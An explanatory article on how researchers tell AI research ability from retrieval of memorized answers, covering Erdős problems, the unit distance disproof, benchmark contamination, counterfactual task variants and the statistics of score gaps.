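# Testing AI research ability with artificially constrained tasks

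## Why is it hard to tell research ability from retrieval?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from text and code that include much of the published scientific record. A model can therefore solve a research problem by retrieval, which means reproducing, with little change, a solution or method from its training data or from a search. It can also use research ability, the skill of proposing, testing and revising ideas when no ready answer is available. Both can produce a correct answer, and most tests record only whether the answer is correct. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to distinguish the two by changing tasks so that the familiar solution no longer works. For example, they alter a rule, forbid a technique, or move the problem into a programming language that barely appears in the model's training data.

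Telling research ability from retrieval takes a lot of work when the task has not been altered, as a study of open mathematics problems shows. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public database of them, each marked open or solved. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics system built on the Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia's own checking component passed 212 of the responses as possibly correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of these. The graders found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the problem Erdős had intended. The other 50 answered a different reading of it, often a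 trivial one.

Nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature. In five cases Aletheia itself identified the published solution. In the other four it produced a correct argument, and the human team later found an earlier one in print. The remaining four results looked new, though two of them settled only one part of a longer problem. At one stage the team believed it had nine new solutions. The paper as first posted claimed five, and the February 2026 revision claims four. The count fell each time because someone clarified what the older literature had already solved, not because of a mathematical error.

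The label "open" meant little more than that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) therefore warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate. The 13 include both proofs and solutions found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that the 700 were unsolved. Amateurs also mistook solved problems for open ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a model had solved Erdős Problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper.

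### From copying an answer to inventing a method

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) draws on a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao to describe retrieval as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution it saw in training. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can count as legitimate research.

In the simplest case, a model copies an answer it saw in training. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks drawn from public Python projects, and developers train their models on the same public code. This leads to contamination, which means that test problems or their solutions appear in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. When OpenAI tested what models remembered, GPT-5.2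 reproduced the real fix for a bug in the web framework Django from a fragment of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did the same for another Django bug when given only the task's ID.

Applying a known method to a new case requires more than retrieval, and one of Aletheia's four new results, Erdős Problem 652, is a clear example. For $n$ points in the plane, each point has a count of the different distances between it and the others, and the points are ranked from the lowest count upwards. The $k$-th count can be as small as some constant $\alpha_k$ times $\sqrt{n}$, and the problem is whether $\alpha_k$ must grow without limit as $k$ grows. Aletheia's proof draws circles around each of the $k$ lowest-ranked points, one for each different distance from that point, so that every remaining point lies on at least $k$ circles. A published theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir limits how often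 points and circles can meet, and this limit implies that $\alpha_k$ grows at least as fast as $k^{1/4}$. The theorem supplies most of the proof, and the new part is recognizing that it applies. Aletheia also stated the theorem with the wrong exponents and attributed it to a source in which Feng and colleagues could find no such result, which looks a lot like imperfect recall.

In practice, copying is hard to distinguish from applying. Aletheia's counterexample for Problem 397 seemed to be its own work until somebody noticed that the problem was nearly identical to one from a 2012 Chinese mathematical olympiad selection test.

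Further along, a solver combines methods that nobody had combined for that purpose, as happened with the unit distance conjecture. Inventing a method goes further still. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) reserves its highest level of mathematical ability for systems that devise new definitions that simplify proofs, and describes such a system as closer to a "theory builder".

### The unit distance conjecture

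In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$, which is only slightly more than $n$. He conjectured that the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows, even for the best arrangements. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. For some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances. In the version of the proof that nine mathematicians worked out afterwards, $\varepsilon$ is only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, but any fixed positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture.

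*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces where the ideas in the model's proof came from. A grid point $(a, b)$ corresponds to the complex number $a + bi$, and Erdős's count depends on how many ways a whole number can be written as a sum of two squares. The model's proof replaces these complex whole numbers with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. It lets the size of the field (its degree) increase without limit while keeping fixed the ordinary primes that the construction uses. It then projects the resulting high-dimensional pattern onto the plane.

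Much of this had already been published. Golod and Shafarevich had supplied the infinite towers of fields, coding theorists had used such towers for decades, and the key counting step resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Letting the degree go to infinity was new for this problem. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that people missed it because the natural generalisation in any fixed field gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so the calculation gave no reason to think that changing the field would help.

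The model could not have copied the result, because nobody had published it and most experts believed the opposite. Whether it shows research ability depends on the standard used, and the nine experts used different ones. Arul Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was impressed but called the construction, with hindsight, a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own. He credited great patience and a wide knowledge of existing machinery. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, if anyone had given them a reason to look for one.

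Timothy Gowers tried to quantify the disagreement. If an expert needs a hint of $k$ bits to reconstruct a proof, and then $t$ units of time to finish it, the difficulty of the proof is something like $2^k + t$, because the expert could also try every possible hint in turn. Hints that are short but very surprising need an adjustment. "Look for a counterexample" might count as a single bit in general, but it counted for more here because so few people doubted the conjecture. Gowers guessed that this proof needed only a fairly short sequence of hints. He thought Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related problem, about how many distinct distances $n$ points must produce, would need a much longer one, because it brought unexpected new tools into the field. Even so, he would have recommended the model's paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

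Others judge research ability by finding the right question rather than by solving problems. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this is the harder part in much of mathematics, and no list of set problems can test it.

Research ability, as defined above, concerns how a solver works, so it does not require every part of the solution to be new. Shankar read the model's reasoning and saw it try ideas from across mathematics and drop them quickly, then work methodically once it found one that worked. The model was proposing, testing and revising ideas with no answer to consult, so the unit distance proof counts as evidence of research ability even though it uses known ingredients. Requiring a solver to invent new theory would set the bar too high, because it would exclude a good deal of what human mathematicians publish.

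### Why a score does not reveal the route

Experts can compare the argument in a mathematical proof with the literature, but most benchmarks produce only a score. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) find that most of the evaluations they classify check whether an output is correct rather than checking the decisions that led to it. For example, one Django task in SWE-bench Verified has hidden tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning mentions that the parameter was introduced around Django 4.1. A capable programmer who didn't remember the parameter would probably have failed, so the score rewarded recall over skill, but the benchmark recorded the result as an ordinary pass.

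One way to guard against retrieval is to use problems that had no published solution before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model cannot remember a solution that first appeared later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a model only on mathematics up to a chosen year and comparing its discoveries with what humans went on to find. Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 Erdős conjectures, chosen by Bloom, that had no known proof or disproof as of August 2026. The models had to settle each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five.

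The repeat attempts provide some extra evidence against retrieval. Astra disproved one conjecture six times, and on a first look the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments; four proofs of another conjecture also contain three. A model reciting one stored solution should give the same argument every time. But using open problems only rules out copying a complete answer. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method that everybody had overlooked.

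A model can also find old answers through the software around it. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a file editor and a code runner. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent when the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action in at least one stage of the research. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, which is the software that supplies the agent's tools, memory and instructions. In the 68-conjecture test, the harness included a command line, a text editor, persistent memory and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so Astra could look up a technique it did not remember.

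*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) illustrates both issues. It describes a harness that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit distance problem after OpenAI's announcement, with internet access off. The harness carried partial results and failed attempts forward over 15 rounds of exploration, and the resulting draft contained the central architecture of OpenAI's solution. This suggests that a weaker model can make substantial progress using known ideas if it persists and keeps track of its work. However, the model could still have learned the solution in training, so the run counts as a rediscovery only if the model's knowledge cutoff falls before the announcement.

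Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it retrieved a result. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs for signs that its four rediscovered solutions came directly from the published ones and found none. They still could not rule out what they call "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without visibly looking it up. Checking proofs by computer doesn't help either, because a proof is equally valid whoever found it first. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that only 38 percent had any reported method for checking that their results were new.

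The recited bug fixes show that models sometimes copy, though the unit distance proof shows they can do more than that. For any particular benchmark, it remains unclear how much of the score comes from copying. Forecasts of automated AI development depend on the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as part of the company's effort to track and forecast how far models can act autonomously. By February 2026, OpenAI had concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test during training, and it stopped reporting them. Anyone who had extrapolated from those scores was partly projecting gains from memorization. This error would matter most for frontier research, where there is no published fix to remember. It would matter less for the large share of AI engineering that consists of fitting known methods to new cases, because retrieval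 is much of that work.

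## How do constrained variants work, and what can a score gap show?

A constrained variant is a task changed to block its familiar solution, and the default task is the unchanged form. Researchers give both to the same model and compare the scores. The model should score about the same on both if it works out its answers, and lower on the variant if it relies on memorized material. Researchers can use the gap to estimate how much of a score depends on the task being familiar, but not to tell where any single answer came from.

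A drop in score can mean different things depending on what the change removed from the task. After some changes, a model can no longer use a memorized answer but can still fully use a memorized method.

### Six kinds of change

The mildest variant is a perturbed task, which changes a problem's numbers or wording but keeps its method of solution. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned 100 grade-school word problems from the public benchmark GSM8K into templates, then filled each template 50 times with different names and numbers. This blocks memorization in the narrow sense used by *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen before, because such memorization survives only small surface changes to a question. But a model that has stored the method for a type of word problem can apply it to the new numbers as easily as to the old ones.

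Some variants change more than a problem's numbers. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) respells the languages in Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, so that knowing something about the real language no longer helps but the solution follows the same logic. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues) rewrites logic problems in equivalent but less recognizable forms, and finds that models often fail problems they handle well in standard form.

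Replacing an assumption produces a counterfactual task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had models add in base 9 instead of base 10, and run programs in "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list from one instead of zero. Position 4 of the string "qrstu" holds a "u" in Python and a "t" in ThonPy. Changes like these block stored answers, as well as stored procedures that work only under the usual assumption. Memory may still help if the new assumption is itself fairly common in the training data, as a popular alternative guitar tuning is, or if the model translates the variant back into its default form. In one of the study's logic tasks, the researchers made premises false by swapping words, so that a statement about dogs might become one about headphones. A model could swap the words back, recall the original problem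 and answer that.

Requiring an unfamiliar programming language stops a model from copying code. If the task is to write a sorting program in a language with almost no public code, the model has no finished program to reproduce, but it can still recall the algorithm in Python and translate it line by line.

Science tasks can similarly alter natural laws. For example, a model might have to run experiments to find the law of gravity in a simulated universe where the force weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Recalling Newton's formula doesn't help, because it gives wrong predictions there. The model can still find the law the standard way, by measuring the force at several distances, plotting both on logarithmic scales and reading off the slope.

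A ban rules out one technique by name. When Wu and colleagues asked models to write code that draws an object upside down, they forbade functions such as `rotate`, because a model could otherwise draw the object upright and then turn it over. A ban leaves every other published technique available. Testers also have to enforce the ban, since a model can rebuild the forbidden function under another name.

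Withholding a method means giving an agent a research problem that somebody has already solved, but removing the solution from its files and cutting off its internet access so it can't look the method up. But as in the rerun of the unit distance problem, the model may still remember the method unless it appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

None of the six rules out retrieval altogether, and they differ in how far they move the task from copying an answer towards inventing a method. In *Re-Imagine*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues try to order such variations using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning (association, intervention and counterfactual). They generate problems for the different levels automatically by editing a symbolic version of the original. A change that blocks more retrieval often makes the task harder as well, and the extra difficulty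 also lowers scores.

### From a score gap to a claim about retrieval

The score gap is the score on the default task minus the score on its variant:

$$G = S_{\text{default}} - S_{\text{variant}}$$

A good design pairs each variant with the default item it was built from, so that the two sets don't differ in topic or style by accident. Wu and colleagues write a task as a function $f_w(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ is the set of background conditions, such as the number base or the rules of Python. An ordinary test for overfitting tries new inputs $x$ with $w$ fixed, while a counterfactual test changes $w$ and keeps the general procedure $f$ the same.

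The gap is evidence of retrieval only if the variant requires the same reasoning as the default task, the two are equally hard, and the model understood the changed rule. If any condition fails, a model that retrieves nothing can still show a gap.

Equal difficulty is the hardest condition to meet, and Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not even exist. Base 11 has one more digit to handle than base 10, and sums in base 9 run to slightly more digits on average. The problem is harder to resolve in their music task, which asks for a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. Musicians often recall the note in the usual key and then shift it. A model that does the same will make more mistakes on the variant than on the default because the variant takes an extra step. But needing that step is itself a sign that the model stored the tune in one key,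 so no adjustment can separate the extra difficulty from the reliance on memory.

### Rival explanations and how to test them

A model may fail a variant because it never took in the new rule. Researchers test for this with a comprehension check, a question that is easy for anyone who has understood the change. For arithmetic in base 9, Wu and colleagues asked which number comes after a given one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used grids of digits in which the solver has to find a pattern and fill the empty cell. The empty cell is always at the bottom right in the original puzzles and somewhere else in the variant. When asked only where the empty cell was, GPT-4 answered correctly for all nine positions and GPT-3.5 for six. Both models' scores still fell from about 81 percent on the original puzzles to about 48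 percent on the variant. Since GPT-4 passed the check, confusion about the format can hardly explain its drop.

A comprehension check is only useful if the model scores highly on it. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 puzzles based on a reordered alphabet and report that it kept at least 30 percent of its original accuracy in all but one of their checks. They conclude that GPT-3 could process the changes. But a model near that lower limit would be misreading the rule most of the time, so misunderstanding could still account for a large part of its score gap. A model can also fail a check even though it understands the rule. For example, checking whether a model understands ThonPy means having it run a short ThonPy program, and it can make mistakes in doing so that are unrelated to the rule.

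Longer or more error-prone work also produces gaps. Suppose a solver gets each step of a calculation right 98 percent of the time. It will finish a 10-step problem correctly about 82 percent of the time, and a 20-step problem about 67 percent. A variant with twice as many steps would then show a 15-point gap without any retrieval. To account for this, researchers can compare the variant with default items that need as many steps or digits, or correct for the difference statistically.

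*GSM-Symbolic* found that models scored lower on its new versions of problems than on the originals, and concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning ability. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of its 25 models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. They also noticed that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals. To correct for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, which gives a rough count of digits, and then estimated the effects of the new version and the digit count together. With that correction, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

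*GSM-Symbolic* had counted more three-digit answers in the new versions than in the originals. It judged arithmetic an unlikely cause of the drop on its harder problem sets, because the models it examined could handle numbers of that size. The later results suggest that this judgment was premature. When Długosz and colleagues had the eight models write Python code and let the computer do the calculating, large numbers no longer made a detectable difference. For two of the eight, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they could find for the original drop was patterns learned from the training data.

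The other 12 models may still have had a gap, because with only 100 original questions, the reanalysis could easily have missed a real drop of a few points. All the models tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters and are well behind current ones.

A score gap may also arise because the model lacks a tool the variant requires. Researchers disagreed about whether this explained GPT models' results on letter puzzles. In the default version, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Two studies, one by Hodel and West and one by Lewis and Mitchell, printed a reordered alphabet and asked for answers that follow it. On the simpler puzzles, people did about as well as before, while the GPT models did much worse. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning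 in large language models*, replied that the variant requires precise counting along a list, a known weakness of language models that has little to do with analogy. They tested GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run code. It did significantly worse than people without code, but about as well as people with it, using the code only to look up the positions of letters.

The reply makes a good case that counting caused much of the gap, but its two runs differed in more than access to code. GPT-4 was told to give only the answer in the run without code, while in the run with code it could reason at length first. Some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning. A cleaner test would change only the tools. It would also keep them narrow, because a tool that can search the web would make retrieval possible again.

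Finally, the variant may be harder for everyone, so researchers usually give both versions to people as a control. In the grid puzzles, people scored 71.5 percent when the empty cell was in its usual place and 77.1 percent when it moved, while GPT-4's score fell from 81.0 to 47.7 percent. Moving the cell therefore didn't make the puzzles harder in general. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, the scores of both people and GPT-4 hardly changed. This suggests that GPT-4's skill at these puzzles depended on the position of the empty cell and not on the digits, which is a more specific finding than "the model was memorizing".

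A human baseline removes only the difficulty that people and models share. People don't need code to find the next letter in a printed alphabet, so their scores couldn't have revealed the counting problem that Webb and colleagues identified. People also rely on habit. Wu and colleagues expect that people might do worse under unfamiliar conditions when short of time, but not when they can reason and revise. If some of the human drop comes from habit, subtracting the human drop from the model's hides that much of the model's own reliance on familiar material. The difference then estimates how much more the model depends on familiarity than people do.

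### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model and a human control group each attempt 100 default items and 100 variant items, and all the items are independent.

| | Default | Variant | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Control group | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The model's raw gap is 30 points. The people lost 10 points on the same change, so the adjusted gap is $30 - 10 = 20$ points.

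The next step is to ask how much of that could be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. A score $p$ on $n$ independent right-or-wrong items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and when scores are independent, the squared standard errors add up. For the adjusted gap, which combines four scores, this gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = \sqrt{0.0058} \approx 0.076$$

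or about 7.6 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from roughly 5 to 35 points. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the interval excludes zero. But the test can't distinguish a model that depends on familiarity slightly more than people do from one that depends on it heavily. It was also a little lucky to find anything: if the true adjusted gap is 20 points, an experiment of this size gives a significant result only about three times in four. Detecting a true adjusted gap of 10 points with 80 percent probability would take about 430 items in each of the four cells.

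If each group attempts the same 100 problems in both versions, some of the noise cancels out, because a problem that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other. With a correlation of 0.3 between the versions, this pairing lowers the standard error from 7.6 to about 6.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller when they both pair the questions and average over repeated answers.

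Variants made from a shared template have the opposite effect. Suppose the 100 items in each cell are 10 templates with 10 versions each, and that anyone who solves one version of a template solves them all. The test then has only 10 independent items per cell. Its standard error rises to about 24 points, and the interval runs from −27 to 67, which is too wide to be useful. Real cases are rarely that extreme, but Miller found that on one reading benchmark, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases, instead of treating each paraphrase as new evidence.

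The subtraction also assumes that a point lost means the same thing for both groups, which is reasonable here because both start at 90 percent. Point losses are hard to compare between groups with very different starting scores, because a fall from 90 to 80 percent doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 50 to 40 percent raises it by only a fifth.

If the variant makes stored answers useless, the model solved 60 of the 100 items some other way. The gap is evidence that the model relies on familiar material for part of its score, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason.

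### Pairing real and invented documents: MemoReason

Pairing is harder with real text than with puzzles, because two documents about different subjects differ in many ways at once. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (September 2026) avoid this problem in their benchmark *MemoReason* by making both documents from one template. They took 100 documents, mostly the introductions of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects such as the Apollo program, and marked the names, dates and numbers. They then filled each template ten times with invented people, places and figures, keeping the structure of the text and the logic of the questions the same.

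Written rules keep the invented documents coherent. Events must stay in their original order, and replacement figures must still add up. For example, if an article mentions 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new numbers of injured and dead must sum to the new total. The team searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the invented names didn't already exist. An AI model drafted the annotations, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

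Each document has 12 questions. Some only require finding a stated fact, while others need arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another kind of inference. Depending on the question, the right answer changes with the invented details, stays the same or isn't in the document. In one invented document, a place called Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938 and a council forms in 1949, and the question is how many years passed in between. A model can't have learned the answer in training, so it has to find the two dates and subtract.

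On questions that needed reasoning and whose answers changed with the details, all nine models scored lower on the invented documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Every drop was statistically significant. The 15.7-point drop in the paper's abstract is the largest single result, from a small model on one type of question. Over all questions, the gap is smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine, fell from 95.67 to 92.30 percent, which still multiplied its error rate by 1.78 because it made few mistakes to begin with.

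If the models were reciting facts instead of reasoning, their wrong answers about an invented document should often match the real article. Tighidet and colleagues found such matches in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the wrong answers to reasoning questions, which is good evidence against simple recitation. Memory may still have helped on the real articles, though. A model that misreads a real article may still answer correctly from memory, while the same misreading of an invented document would produce an ordinary mistake rather than a recited fact. The results are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it.

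The shared templates control well for length and structure but less well for the strangeness of the names. When the answer changed, scores also fell on questions that only required finding a stated fact, which takes very little reasoning. The drop was 1.9 to 9.3 points, depending on the model. Part of the gap may therefore come from reading unfamiliar names rather than reasoning about them. Unfamiliar names can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.45 points on questions with unchanged answers when the researchers kept the real names and replaced only the numbers and dates.

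There was no human control group either, so it's unclear whether people also read invented histories less accurately than real ones. More reasoning didn't remove the gap for GPT-OSS 20B. Its overall gap was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting, which the main runs used for the GPT-OSS models, and about 4.4 points at both higher settings.

*MemoReason* is strong evidence that familiar content still helps recent models, though fairly little. Both *MemoReason* and *SynthWorlds*, which builds a real and a synthetic world with identical structure, test the use of stored facts. Models can still use stored methods in both designs. For example, a model that subtracts 1938 from 1949 is using a procedure it has seen many times.

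### When a model shows no gap

A test may find no significant gap only because it was too small. If the model in the worked example had scored 70 percent on the variant instead of 60, its adjusted gap would have been 10 points, with an interval from about −5 to 25. That result is not significant, but it is compatible with a large gap. To claim no meaningful gap, researchers have to decide beforehand how small a gap is negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within those limits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests of this kind. With a limit of 5 points in either direction and all four scores at 90 percent, such a test would need about 550 items per cell.

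Very low scores also hide gaps. On the hardest letter puzzles that Lewis and Mitchell tried, people averaged 26 percent and GPT-4 about 20 percent, and reordering the alphabet made little difference to either because their scores had little room to fall. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the smallest overall gaps in *MemoReason*, at 1.37 points, yet it came seventh of the nine models on the invented documents. Very high scores can hide gaps too, if the items are so easy that even a weakened method solves them.

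Even a precisely measured gap of zero, with scores well away from both extremes, has more than one explanation. The variant may have been in the training data. Wu and colleagues note that the internet probably contains code for drawing rotated versions of the objects they used, and they did not try to find conditions that were new to every model. The model may also have translated the variant back into its default form, which is how they explain the generally high scores on the logic task with swapped words.

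If neither happened, the model has a method that works under both sets of conditions. This is a real ability, but narrower than research ability. Someone who adds equally well in base 9 and base 10 understands addition but may never have had an original idea about numbers. In most of these tests, the researchers state the new rule, choose the question and know the answer in advance, so the model doesn't have to decide what is worth trying, or notice that an approach is failing and replace it. Altered laws, bans and withheld methods can leave more of that work to the model, as long as the task doesn't also reveal which approach to use.

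## Do models do worse when the rules of a familiar task change?

Models from 2023 did much worse when researchers changed the rules of a familiar task, even when they could answer simple questions about the new rule. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, seem to have narrowed this gap. GPT-5, for example, can follow most altered rules of arithmetic, but it still plays much worse chess in positions that would rarely occur in a real game.

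### Eleven tasks with one assumption changed

Wu and colleagues changed one assumption in each of 11 tasks. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, running programs, writing programs, finding the subject and verb of a sentence, logical deduction, locating objects from compass directions, drawing with code, fingering chords, recalling notes from tunes, judging chess openings and playing the card game SET. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

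GPT-4 was generally the strongest of the four. These are some of its scores with the step-by-step instruction:

| Task | What changed | Default | Variant | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a program returns | List positions count from one | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
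| Locating objects | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

Confusion about the new rule can't explain most of these drops. In the chess task, GPT-4 named the new starting squares of the knights and bishops correctly every time, but it scored only 53.6 percent when judging whether four-move openings played from those squares were legal. Guessing would score 50 percent, because half of the openings were legal.

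The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. Claude got 0.9 percent of the base-9 sums right, but it also failed more than half of the questions that checked whether it understood base 9. Wu and colleagues concede that misunderstanding may explain part of such a drop, but they argue that a fall from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy still suggests that the model's method depends on the usual conditions.

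In arithmetic, the size of GPT-4's drop depended more on how common the new base was than on how close it was to base 10. GPT-4 scored 38.6 percent in base 9 and 56.5 percent in base 11, the two nearest bases, but 60.2 percent in base 8 and 74.0 percent in base 16, which programmers often use. Among the altered guitar tunings, it did best in drop-D, which many guitarists use. A model that learned each condition separately from examples would show this pattern.

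The gap between base 10 and the less familiar bases widened when the numbers being added grew from two digits to four. GPT-4's score fell from 98.2 to 83.4 percent in base 10, from 38.6 to 14.6 percent in base 9 and from 74.0 to 9.1 percent in base 16. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller decline in base 10 to memorization. GPT-4 could plausibly have memorized the 8,100 possible two-digit sums, but it can hardly have memorized most of the 81 million four-digit ones. A well-practiced method better explains its score on the longer sums, so the gap probably reflects practice as well as recall.

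GPT-4 also improved a lot when its prompt included worked examples. With 16 examples, its base-9 score rose from 38.6 to 88.4 percent, and its base-8 score reached 99.9 percent, matching base 10. The examples showed the steps, so they may have taught GPT-4 a method or only prompted it to use one it already had. Either way, its original score was not the limit of what it could do. Its scores in bases 9, 11 and 16 were still below base 10, and the gains were leveling off by the 16th example.

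The models beat chance on most of the variants, and those that did better on the default tasks usually did better on the variants too. Wu and colleagues therefore place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, rather than concluding that the models merely recite, and they think ordinary benchmarks remain useful. They claim that part of each default score comes from procedures that don't transfer to new conditions.

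The link between default and variant scores had exceptions. On the compass task, PaLM-2 scored 84 percent by default, lower than GPT-4, but reached 91 percent with the compass turned by 180 degrees. This may be because the models had trained on different data and were used to different conditions.

The study did not test people on the same tasks. Its expectation that people would cope given enough time rests on a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone can do in principle, and performance, what they manage under given conditions. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but many adults would probably also make mistakes adding in base 9 without pen and paper. The performance gaps in the paper therefore show that the models depended on familiar conditions, but not that they depended on them more than people do.

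### Altered alphabets and the comparison with people

Human scores are available for the letter and grid puzzles described in the previous section. GPT-4 fell behind people when the alphabet was reordered, but roughly matched them when it could run code.

Lewis and Mitchell and their critics, Webb and colleagues, mostly agree about the scores but disagree about whether counting along an unfamiliar alphabet is part of the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues have the better argument about whether GPT-4 can draw an analogy, because a model can identify the right pattern and still miscount. But the weakness still matters, whatever its cause, if the test is meant to show how well GPT-4 handles unfamiliar material. It matters less for a research agent, which would normally be able to run code.

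The reply doesn't explain the results on the grid puzzles, which don't require counting along an alphabet. GPT-4's score fell sharply when the empty cell was in a different position, but people's scores did not. The grid results are therefore stronger evidence than the letter results that GPT-4 depended on familiar formats.

Access to code can also make a test meaningless. A model that can run Python could add in base 9 by calling a function that converts between bases. This would remove the gap without showing whether the model could do the addition itself.

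### Grade-school problems with new details

Other researchers kept the rules of arithmetic but changed the problems, to test whether models scored high on GSM8K because they had seen its problems before.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder.

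The worst models scored about 8 percent lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's showed a consistent gap, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed almost none. Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K's own problems. Models that were more likely to do so tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memorization accounts for part of the gap, but much of the variation between models remains unexplained.

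Even models with a clear gap could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost about 6 percent and still solved more than half of GSM1k.

The leading models may have shown no gap because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models were good enough not to need memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model from contamination. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a model can see a test in training and still gain almost nothing from it.

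*GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024) found that some models scored lower when the names and numbers in math problems were changed. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 88 to 82.1 percent and Gemma 2 9B's from 87 to 79.1 percent, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 95 to 94.9 percent. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

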